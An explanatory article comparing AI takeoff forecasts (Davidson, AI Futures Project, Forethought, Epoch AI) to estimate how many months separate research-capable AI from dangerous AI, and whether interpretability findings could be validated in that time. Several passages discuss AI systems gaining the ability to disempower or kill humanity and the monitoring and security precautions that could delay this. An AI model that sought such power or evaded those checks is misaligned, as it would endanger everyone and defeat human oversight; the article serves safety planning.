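# How many months lie between AI that can do research and AI that is dangerous: what takeoff models estimate, and whether interpretability findings could be validated in that time

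## Which interval is being estimated, and where does it begin and end?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at important work to far beyond it. Since 2023, several groups of forecasters have built quantitative models of takeoff, all based on the same feedback loop. AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, which speeds up the research and produces better AI systems, which take over more of the work. The speed of this loop is disputed, and estimates of how long takeoff would last range from a few months to several decades, depending on the model and its inputs.

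People who work on AI safety care most about the calendar time between AI that can do AI research and AI that is dangerous. AI that can work out how to make models stronger can probably also help work out whether they are safe. If it arrives well before AI that could do catastrophic harm, people could use the time between to check the models they have before building the next ones, with research labour that is cheap, fast and not yet a threat in itself. Five years would leave plenty of time for this, but five weeks probably would not.

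This checking draws on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out which of those numbers do what. A finding might be that a pattern of internal activity grows stronger whenever researchers have instructed a model to lie. Validating this finding means testing whether it is true, holds in new cases and can be relied on in a safety decision. The researchers would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the lying changes, try subjects and languages not used in the discovery, repeat the work on the next model, and learn how often the model lies while the pattern stays weak. AI could probably do much of the coding for this very quickly, but deciding what would count as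 a convincing test takes a different skill.

### The sweet spot

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the zone where such work would be useful the "sweet spot". In this zone, the most advanced AI systems can radically improve what he calls the security factors, meaning people's ability to build stronger AI safely, to judge how risky a step is, and to hold back when the risk is too high, but they have no workable way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He calls the zone beyond this the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take control and people depend on them choosing not to.

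The upper edge of the sweet spot depends as much on precautions as on the AI. Better computer security and closer monitoring may close off a route to power that a system would otherwise have, so people can move the edge outwards, and AI labour can help them do it.

Carlsmith allows that the sweet spot may not exist. AI good enough to transform safety work might already be good enough to seize power, or that ability could even come first. The sweet spot might also exist but be so narrow, given how fast AI is advancing, that developers pass through it before they can use it. Or they might reach it and fail to get good safety work out of their systems, for instance because they cannot tell good safety research from bad. He also worries that AI may become good at making AI stronger long before it becomes good at making AI safe.

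The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, are even more pessimistic. As Carlsmith understands their view, AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans, probably cognitively enhanced ones, have made radical progress on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. If they are right, the length of the interval hardly matters, because nobody could safely use AI labour to solve alignment during it.

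The sweet spot is the range of capability in which AI can do research but is not yet dangerous. How many months it lasts depends on how fast AI crosses that range. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) treats takeoff time as roughly the distance to cover divided by the average speed. Faster AI research therefore shortens the interval even if the range stays the same width.

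*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a more hopeful ending in which the leading company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the company has only "a few months of lead time", so it has little chance to test whether the change has worked. In the scenario, it happens to work. Lifland and his colleagues also tried to write a good ending for a world in which two or three months of slowing down is not enough, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic. Lead time is a company's head start over a rival, not the interval itself, but it limits how much of the interval a cautious company can use.

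### Where the interval could begin

"Can do research" covers too much to be a usable starting line, so each group of forecasters has picked something narrower.

Davidson's interval starts earliest, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies needed. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He also applies the same percentages separately to the tasks in software and hardware research, and that version is closer to the question of when AI can do research.

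The AI Futures Project starts the interval at a coding milestone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, begins at the superhuman coder (SC). With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of an SC as it has human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The model that replaced it, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), begins at the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the group's later description, a company with an AC would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AC is weaker than an SC, so an interval measured from AC begins earlier.

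With either kind of coder, humans may still be choosing which experiments to run. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), no longer needs them to, since it can do everything the best human AI researcher does. The two models define a SAR differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland require it to work 30 times faster than the best researcher, with 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. In the newer model, it only has to match what the company would achieve if each of its researchers were as skilled as the best one.

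Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts its software-only model at ASARA, its term for AI that fully automates AI research. At that point there are 30 AI workers for each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times faster than a human. ASARA is close to the SAR of *AI 2027*, so Forethought's model starts after a good part of the interval in the other models has passed.

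In interpretability research, an automated coder could build and run the experiments in a validation plan, while people still decided what to test and what the results meant. At SAR or ASARA, AI could make those judgments too, at least in capability research. Carlsmith's worry about uneven arrival depends on whether skill at choosing capability experiments carries over to choosing safety experiments.

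### Where it could end

The end points are levels of ability at which danger seems likely, not definitions of danger. Davidson's interval ends when AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, and he thinks it very likely that by then AI "could permanently disempower all of humanity if it wanted to". The nearest equivalent in the AI Futures Model is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The working test for TED-AI is whether it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

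Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a higher milestone. At virtually every cognitive task, an ASI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. Both AI Futures models also include the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is defined by the same doubled lead in AI research alone. AI companies set their own danger thresholds for abilities such as helping someone make a weapon, and an AI might cross one of those much earlier.

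| Stage | Davidson | Forethought | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do a fifth of cognitive work | Start: 20% of tasks | | | |
| AI can do all the coding | | | Start: SC | Start: AC |
| AI can do all AI research | End for research tasks: 100% | Start: ASARA | SAR (30 times the speed and number) | SAR (lower bar) |
| AI far surpasses humans at AI research | | | SIAR | SIAR |
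| AI matches top experts at nearly everything | End for the whole economy: 100% | | | Possible end: TED-AI |
| AI far surpasses humans at nearly everything | | | End: ASI | Possible end: ASI |
| What improves along the way | Software, chips, spending | Software only | Software only | Software and the supply of chips |

Forethought's column has no end point because its model estimates how many years of ordinary AI progress fit into a short time after ASARA, rather than the time to a final milestone. The rows are only roughly in order. The AI Futures Project warns that its model translates research ability into general ability very crudely, so the lower half of its column deserves less trust than the upper half.

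The choice of end point can change the estimate considerably, even with the same forecaster and start point. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives a median of about 1.25 years from automated coder to TED-AI, and two years from automated coder to superintelligence.

### What the models measure

To get from one milestone to the next, the models need a measure of progress, and most of them use effective compute: the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. In Davidson's illustration, one arithmetic operation with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020, so a company that trained on identical chips for an identical time in both years would have ten times the effective compute in the later one. He breaks the quantity down as

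effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Effective compute rises tenfold, or by one order of magnitude, if software becomes twice as efficient, chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar, and the company spends two and a half times as much.

The measure is convenient but shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed. Much of the progress that researchers have credited to better algorithms may come from better training data, or from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes as "increasingly fraught" the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability, and its website now shows an index of benchmark results by default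 instead.

The formula also separates software (algorithms and data) from hardware (the amount of computing power). A company can use a better training method in its next training run, but it can't use a better chip design until factories produce the chip in quantity. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, therefore treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. A takeoff driven by software alone could be the quickest because it needs no new hardware, but it could also stall for lack of chips to run experiments on. Models that hold the chip supply fixed leave out the possibility that new chips might end such a stall.

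Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it the progress multiplier. By their definition, a company has an uplift of 5 if it does in one week with AI what would have taken it five weeks without. The figure depends on which work is measured. For example, they guess that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but AI software research as a whole only about 5 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

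That decision takes research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. Lifland's median estimate in the 2026 update is that the best researcher at a leading company gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher does. Once AI writes all the code and chips are the limiting resource, better taste is the main remaining way to speed up research, so the AI Futures Model relies heavily on it for the period after the automated coder.

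### How to read the forecasts

The modellers do not know the right values for their inputs, so they set a range of plausible values for each one. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Half of the simulated results fall below the median, and the 80% range covers all but the lowest tenth and the highest tenth.

One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Its median date for a superintelligent AI researcher is November 2027, with an 80% range from May 2027 to 2034. So the gap is eight months or less in half of the simulated futures, two months or less in a tenth, and about seven years or longer in another tenth. Takeoff forecasts are nearly always lopsided like this, because a gap cannot be shorter than zero but can be very long.

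An 80% range of this kind reflects the forecaster's doubts about the inputs, many of which are intuitive guesses, but it is calculated as if the equations were correct, so it should not be read like an opinion poll's margin of error. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore publish the newer model's output alongside adjusted figures that they actually believe. Since the mid-2026 update, their dates have also been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies chose to slow down, the interval could be longer than the forecast.

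It is tempting to work out the interval by subtracting one published median from another, and this gives the wrong answer. In the AXRP interview Lifland's median date for an automated coder is 2032 and his median for TED-AI is 2035, three years later. Yet his median time from one to the other is only about 1.25 years. He attributes the mismatch to adding two distributions with long tails. Five equally likely futures, with invented round numbers, are enough to reproduce it:

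| Future | AC arrives | Time from AC to TED-AI | TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| B | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 |
| C | 2032 | 8 years | 2040 |
| D | 2034 | 1 year | 2035 |
| E | 2040 | 10 years | 2050 |
| Median | 2032 | 1 year | 2035 |

Future C has the middle date for the automated coder, but its slow takeoff puts it fourth for TED-AI, where future D has the middle date. The two medians now come from different futures, and the three years between them are not the typical wait in any sense. The difference between the average dates, 2032.8 and 2037.0, does equal the average gap of 4.2 years, though the two slow futures account for most of it.

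Lifland's figures give anyone planning to validate interpretability findings after the automated coder arrives a roughly even chance of having more than fifteen months before TED-AI. Subtracting his two median dates would give an interval more than twice as long. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his automated-coder median from early 2032 to mid-2030 and his TED-AI median about a year and a half earlier, so the two are about as far apart as before.

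## What do compute-centric models estimate?

Compute-centric models treat takeoff as a distance covered at some speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which takes this approach, gave a median estimate of about three years in June 2023. Some of its inputs are now out of date, but it still shows clearly what would make takeoff short.

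### How far is it from 20% to 100%?

Davidson guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, and training it to do 20% of those tasks would take about 10³². This gap is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

Davidson's evidence for four orders of magnitude is thin, as he admits, and it supports a range of estimates. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, which would be a 90,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude.

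Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would, "extrapolating heroically", be associated with about 120 extra points, which he thought was enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute, so this argument puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. But the argument assumes that all ability lies on a single scale. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could automate a fifth of the economy long before it could automate the rest.

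Handing over part of a job means reorganising the work around the AI, so AI that is good enough to be worth the trouble may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would narrow the gap. But the hardest tasks may require training on projects that last months instead of seconds, and that could push the gap above five orders of magnitude. The estimate of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between all these arguments, and nobody has measured the gap.

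### How fast would people cross it without AI's help?

To model the speed, Davidson borrowed a semi-endogenous growth model from economics. "Endogenous" means that technology improves because people put effort into research, so the model calculates progress from that effort instead of extending a trend line. "Semi" means that ideas get harder to find. A research team of constant size achieves a smaller percentage improvement every year, so steady progress takes ever more effort. The supply of researchers and money normally limits how long that effort can keep growing, but AI that does research would loosen the limit.

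Davidson fitted this model to past spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. This figure is an early estimate of r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced about five doublings of operations per dollar. If cumulative software spending grew by 25% a year, software efficiency would grow by about 31% a year and double every 2.2 years.

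He expected investors to "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and spending to climb steeply from then on. Developers could also raise effective compute quickly by giving a growing share of the world's chips to a single training run, until that share reached its ceiling. Altogether, he estimated that effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first (fivefold) and 0.4 later (two and a half times). At an average of 0.5 a year, growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

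### What does partial automation add?

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in AI research. The people who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. If AI supplies at least that much labour to each of its own tasks, research output at least doubles. AI labour is easy to copy, so it can grow much further, but the human tasks then limit total output. Under Davidson's guess about the strength of this bottleneck, unlimited AI labour would raise output eightfold at most.

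In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, he guesses, by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest boost | Largest boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Acceleration comes mainly from a feedback loop in which each boost from automation brings forward the effective compute that automates the next tasks. The boosts are small at first but become very large. Davidson also assumed that automation speeds progress by making the world richer, which leaves more money for chips, and that research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI able to do 20% of economic tasks might already do 40% of research tasks. However, he let a shortage of chips for experiments slow software research.

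His estimate changed as he added these pieces:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human effort only | 8 |
| Full model, human effort only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 4 |
| The same, with research possibly easier to automate | 3 |

The full model initially gives twelve years, longer than simple division does, because it includes bottlenecks that division omits. Automation then shortens the estimate to five years.

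### What growth would a three-year takeoff need?

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take four years to grow by four orders of magnitude. Doing so in three years would require average growth of about 21.5-fold a year (10^(4/3)). In Davidson's simple calculation, human effort alone produced about threefold growth.

The four orders of magnitude and the three years in his summary come from different calculations. His best-guess run had a gap of exactly four orders of magnitude and took five years to cross it, which requires about 6.3-fold growth a year. The three years come from runs in which he varied the inputs. The median gap in those runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude, because he had discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than it visibly did in 2023. Crossing that smaller gap in three years requires about 12.6-fold growth a year.

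The size of the gap matters about as much as the speed:

| Gap | At tenfold growth a year | At 21.5-fold growth a year | Human effort only, by Davidson's simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2 years | 1.5 years | 2 to 3 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 4 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 6 years | 4.5 years | 12 to 13 years |

The last column is uneven because the growing share of chips can quickly cover about one order of magnitude, which is half of a small gap but only a sixth of a large one. In the full model, if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI reaches 20% automation and starts helping earlier.

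Growth in the simulation is nowhere near steady. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.4 years for software efficiency and 2.7 years for operations per dollar. Two years before, both take 1.2 years to double. With one year left, the doubling times are 0.2 and 0.3 years. If those rates held for a whole year, software and chips together would multiply effective compute about 300-fold, even without any increase in spending. (The medians for software and chips come from different runs, so the product is only a rough guide.)

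The AI labour available to validate interpretability findings would therefore be weak for most of the three years and strong only near the end. The final burst may also be unrealistically fast. A doubling time of 0.2 years is about ten weeks, while large training runs can take months, and the model includes no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work.

### How wide is the spread?

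The simulation's 80% range runs from under ten months to more than twelve years. Davidson also published his own probabilities, using his judgment to adjust for what the simulation leaves out.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation, software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
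| Davidson's own view, software and hardware research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

He widened the range at the short end because a sudden jump in ability could carry AI across even a large gap in a few months, and at the long end because the model leaves out the time needed to gather data, deploy systems and move people to new work. He made no allowance for a slowdown out of caution.

Takeoff takes longer when measured by research tasks than by tasks across the whole economy, because the measurement starts earlier. If research is easier to automate, AI can do 20% of research tasks while progress is still slow. By the time it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may be doing most of the research, and progress is already fast.

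The model's web page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Its median date for full automation is also later, 2045 instead of 2043, so it probably reports a different run or slightly different inputs. Changes in the set-up can easily move the median that far, as the step from four years to three shows. The difference of about eight months is small compared with an 80% range of nearly twelve years.

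The compute needed for full automation is the input that matters most. When Davidson lowered the median estimate from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 for the whole economy, but only from 4.3 to 3.7 for research tasks. A lower requirement shortens takeoff partly because the compute gap between partial and full automation can't be larger than the total increase still needed. Developers also reach that gap while many of the world's chips are still available to add to a single training run.

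Davidson expected AI to very significantly surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks less than a year after full automation, unless people chose to slow down. He expected this even though several things could delay progress, such as expensive experiments, long training runs and software improvements that had become much harder to find. Software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year, and full automation would multiply the labour in software research more than tenfold, so he thought the next doubling might take a month or less.

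### What happened when newer data went in?

Davidson's growth assumptions were too low. His model extended a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. He made his own forecasts for spending and chips, but followed Cotra in cautiously assuming that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while data from the research group Epoch AI show 10.7-fold growth. They were close on spending and on the price of chips. Their largest error was on algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year. Algorithms instead became about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on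 one study of image classifiers, and had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with the Epoch figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the estimated date of human-level AI moved up to 2030. The growth data account for only part of that shift, because Crox also judged that the models of late 2024 could already do around 2.5% of AI research tasks, and so lowered his estimate of the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². The AI Futures Project also puts the updated model's median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

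The new inputs changed the estimated date of takeoff much more than its length. In the model, the time between investors recognizing AI's potential and full automation was about four years with the old inputs and two to three years with the new ones.

At 10.7-fold growth a year, four orders of magnitude take 3.9 years without any acceleration. Davidson's simple calculation in 2023 gave eight years for the same distance. A takeoff of one or two years still depends on AI speeding up research, but one of around four years no longer does, provided that the gap is about four orders of magnitude and companies can keep multiplying their spending on training.

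### What does GATE add?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), the later model of this family, keeps the link from effective compute to automated tasks but places it in a fuller model of the world economy. Davidson had set the growth of investment by hand, using what he called "hacky assumptions". In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the long-run value of consumption. Investment rises before AI pays off because the planner anticipates the returns.

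In the model, each additional chip also costs more the faster the planner expands the stock of chips. Epoch AI makes this increase much steeper for chips than for ordinary capital because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. An optional setting makes investors unsure how much of the economy AI can ever automate, so they invest less at first and revise their beliefs as AI passes each level they had thought might be the limit.

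With the default inputs, full automation takes 10^36.5 effective operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude less. Epoch AI assumes that going from 20% to 100% automation makes up 55% of this gap, or about six orders of magnitude, while Davidson assumes four. Both teams admit that their evidence for the size of this range is weak.

Epoch AI published no headline estimate of the time from 20% to 100%. Its summary of early results describes economic growth speeding up over roughly a decade as automation spreads, and most tasks becoming automatable within two decades even under conservative assumptions. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034 when run with its median inputs.

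These figures deserve less weight than Davidson's because Epoch AI does not offer them as forecasts. With the default inputs, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI says that the model still needs calibrating with real-world data. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), adds that a single planner cannot represent companies racing one another or holding back a finished system, both of which would considerably affect the length of the interval.

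### Do these models measure the right interval?

They do so only loosely. The starting point, Davidson's 20%, is a share of economic value, so AI could reach it by taking over bookkeeping and customer service while remaining useless at designing an experiment. AI could also do nearly all AI research, which is a tiny part of the economy, while falling well short of 20% overall. In model runs where that happens, the time between research-capable AI and full automation is longer than the economy-wide figure.

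His version for research tasks fits better, but it starts when AI can do a fifth of the tasks in software and hardware research, which is too early because people still do most of the work at that point. If "can do research" means doing most of it, some of the 4.3 years has already passed by then, and progress is faster in the rest. GATE doesn't offer a better starting point, because the input to research in Epoch AI's equations is money. Automation speeds up research by enlarging the economy that pays for it, and the model has no separate step in which AI takes over research.

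The model's end point, AI that can do 100% of tasks, may also not mark when AI becomes dangerous. Davidson says his framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, or when unaligned AI would kill everyone. When setting out the strongest case for a fast takeoff, he suggests that AI would probably have the power to kill everyone before it could do 100% of tasks, and that the first clear warnings would probably come after it could do 20%. The time between a clear warning and serious danger could then be shorter than three years, even if the model's estimates were correct.

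The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to have built a model that works well for the period after AI has completely taken over AI research. Davidson's estimate of less than a year to superintelligence concerns only that period.

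## How long would the interval last if only software improved?

Davidson and two co-authors have since studied that period in more detail. They begin at ASARA, the point when AI has taken over all AI research, and hold the number of chips fixed, so any progress has to come from software. If that progress keeps speeding itself up, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

### Why progress might speed up or fizzle out

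Daniel Eth and Davidson made the basic case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained ASARA could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. They expect the copies to do the work of millions of top researchers, or perhaps only a few thousand at first if each copy needs a lot of thinking time to match a person. They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that this much extra labour might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

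After that first jump, the pace depends on whether AI labour grows faster than research gets harder. Their illustration begins with one AI that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and the number keeps growing by half each time, the two AIs finish in a month and a half and the third doubling is quicker still. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though in reality some physical limit would stop them.

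The returns to software research, r, is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. When r is 1, each doubling of software takes exactly twice as much work as the last, and the pace of progress stays constant. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling after ASARA takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, so the next four last 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

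Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists by comparing the growth of human research effort with the growth of software efficiency. For image recognition, Epoch AI's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, because the efficiency figures leave out improvements in what AI can do. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which ASARA would not have in this scenario.

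### The equations

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned the argument into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model has three equations:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1 − β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1 − α)

L = dS

S is the level of AI software, and Ṡ is the speed at which it rises. By their definition, software doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. R is the total research input, which combines cognitive labour (L) with computing power for experiments (C). Labour grows in step with software because AI does all the research, while C stays constant. The other symbols are:

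- α, the weight of labour relative to computing power. At the median value of 0.5, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times as much research input.
- λ, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. At 0.6, doubling the research input makes software improve about one and a half times as fast.
- β, which measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The median inputs imply 0.25.
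- a, b, c and d, constants that set the units and the starting speed.

Putting the second and third equations into the first makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα − β). The extra AI labour contributes λα and the growing difficulty takes away β, so r is the ratio λα/β, which is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. If p stands for λα, then

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

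Eth and Davidson's month-by-month examples amount to setting p at 1, which is why their doubling times change so quickly. With p at 0.3 and r at 3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, instead of 37% less, so an explosion in this model speeds up fairly gradually, at least in its early stages.

The model also sets a ceiling on how good software can become. Every doubling lowers r by the same amount, so r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

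### Where the inputs come from

The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves just after ASARA arrives than it did from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden draw it from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers they surveyed thought ASARA would make overall AI progress about five times faster, which means ten times faster for software if software accounts for half of all progress. When the researchers estimated the sources of the gain separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. The model's equations give about 15, the product of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 from having them think 30 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

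They consider ASARA weaker than AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher, because each ASARA worker is only as capable as the human researcher it replaces. They think ASARA is probably closer to the superhuman coder, so their starting point may come fairly early in AI 2027's sequence.

For r, they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The median of 1.2 is the result of a chain of adjustments to the image-recognition figure:

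| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| The easier improvements run out before 2030 | 1.2 |

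Some of these steps are based on data, while others are largely judgement. The drop from 3 to 1.7, for instance, comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition, one of which kept the target performance fixed and found slower progress. Each step effectively multiplies r by a factor, so if any one factor were a sixth smaller, the median would fall to 1 and the expected acceleration would disappear.

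The last main input is how far ASARA's software will be from the best software possible. By one estimate, a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training ASARA will take about 10²⁸. Allowing for error, they estimate that ASARA's training will be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They think software could then improve on human learning by another 4 to 10, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

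### One run by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months. This is faster than the six months that Eth and Davidson gave for efficiency, because it also includes gains in capability. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling after ASARA takes about 11 days.

They assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from computing power. Software alone would therefore need to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress. With one doubling every three months, six years of progress is 24 doublings, which would take about nine months at 11 days each. This estimate depends heavily on the speed-up. The same progress would take three years with a constant speed-up of 2, but little more than two months with a constant speed-up of 32.

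The next table shows how the nine-month figure changes with r when p is 0.3. The last column includes the ceiling, set at the median distance of 11 years of progress, or 88 doublings.

| Starting r | Second doubling compared with the first | 24 doublings if r stays the same | 24 doublings if r falls towards the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 5.6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 9 months | 12 months |
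| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 months | 7 months |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 3 months | 3 months |

With the median inputs, software improvements alone produce three years of progress in about seven months. After 15 doublings, however, r has fallen below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The next three years of progress take about 19 months, and by then software is improving no faster than it did before ASARA.

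In the table, doubling r from 1.2 to 2.4 shortens the interval by about four months, while halving it from 1.2 to 0.6 adds more than eleven years. Knowing only that r is "around 1" is therefore not enough to tell whether three years of progress would take a few months or a decade.

### What the simulation gives

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. The results, rounded as they recommend, are:

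| Progress from software alone | Within 12 months | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

If the fast period begins as soon as ASARA arrives, there is about a 40% chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress within four months, and a 60% chance within twelve. The 50% mark would fall between the two, which is consistent with the median run's seven months. In the other 40% of runs, that much progress takes more than a year or never happens. These times are slightly too short if counted from ASARA's arrival, because the simulation includes any 12-month stretch with enough progress, and when r is above 1 the fastest stretch may begin some months after ASARA.

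Making the model more realistic changes the results only modestly. In one variant, developers spend part of each software gain on shortening training runs so that training does not delay progress, and the probabilities hardly change. In another, AI speeds up research gradually for five years before ASARA. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays close to 60%, but the chance of ten years' progress rises from about 20% to about 30%, mostly because Davidson and Houlden also start that variant with a higher r and more room for improvement. By their rough calculation, the main model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median.

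Companies would almost certainly keep adding chips after ASARA, so real progress could be faster than in the model. But the model's seven-month estimate assumes that the company never pauses for people to understand what is happening, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risk.

### Three years of progress towards what?

None of these figures is an estimate of how long AI would take to become dangerous. Roughly three years separate GPT-2, which could barely hold a train of thought, from the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more separate ChatGPT from o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Another advance of that size, starting from AI that can already do all AI research, would probably produce systems well beyond human ability in many fields, though that alone would not mean they could overpower people.

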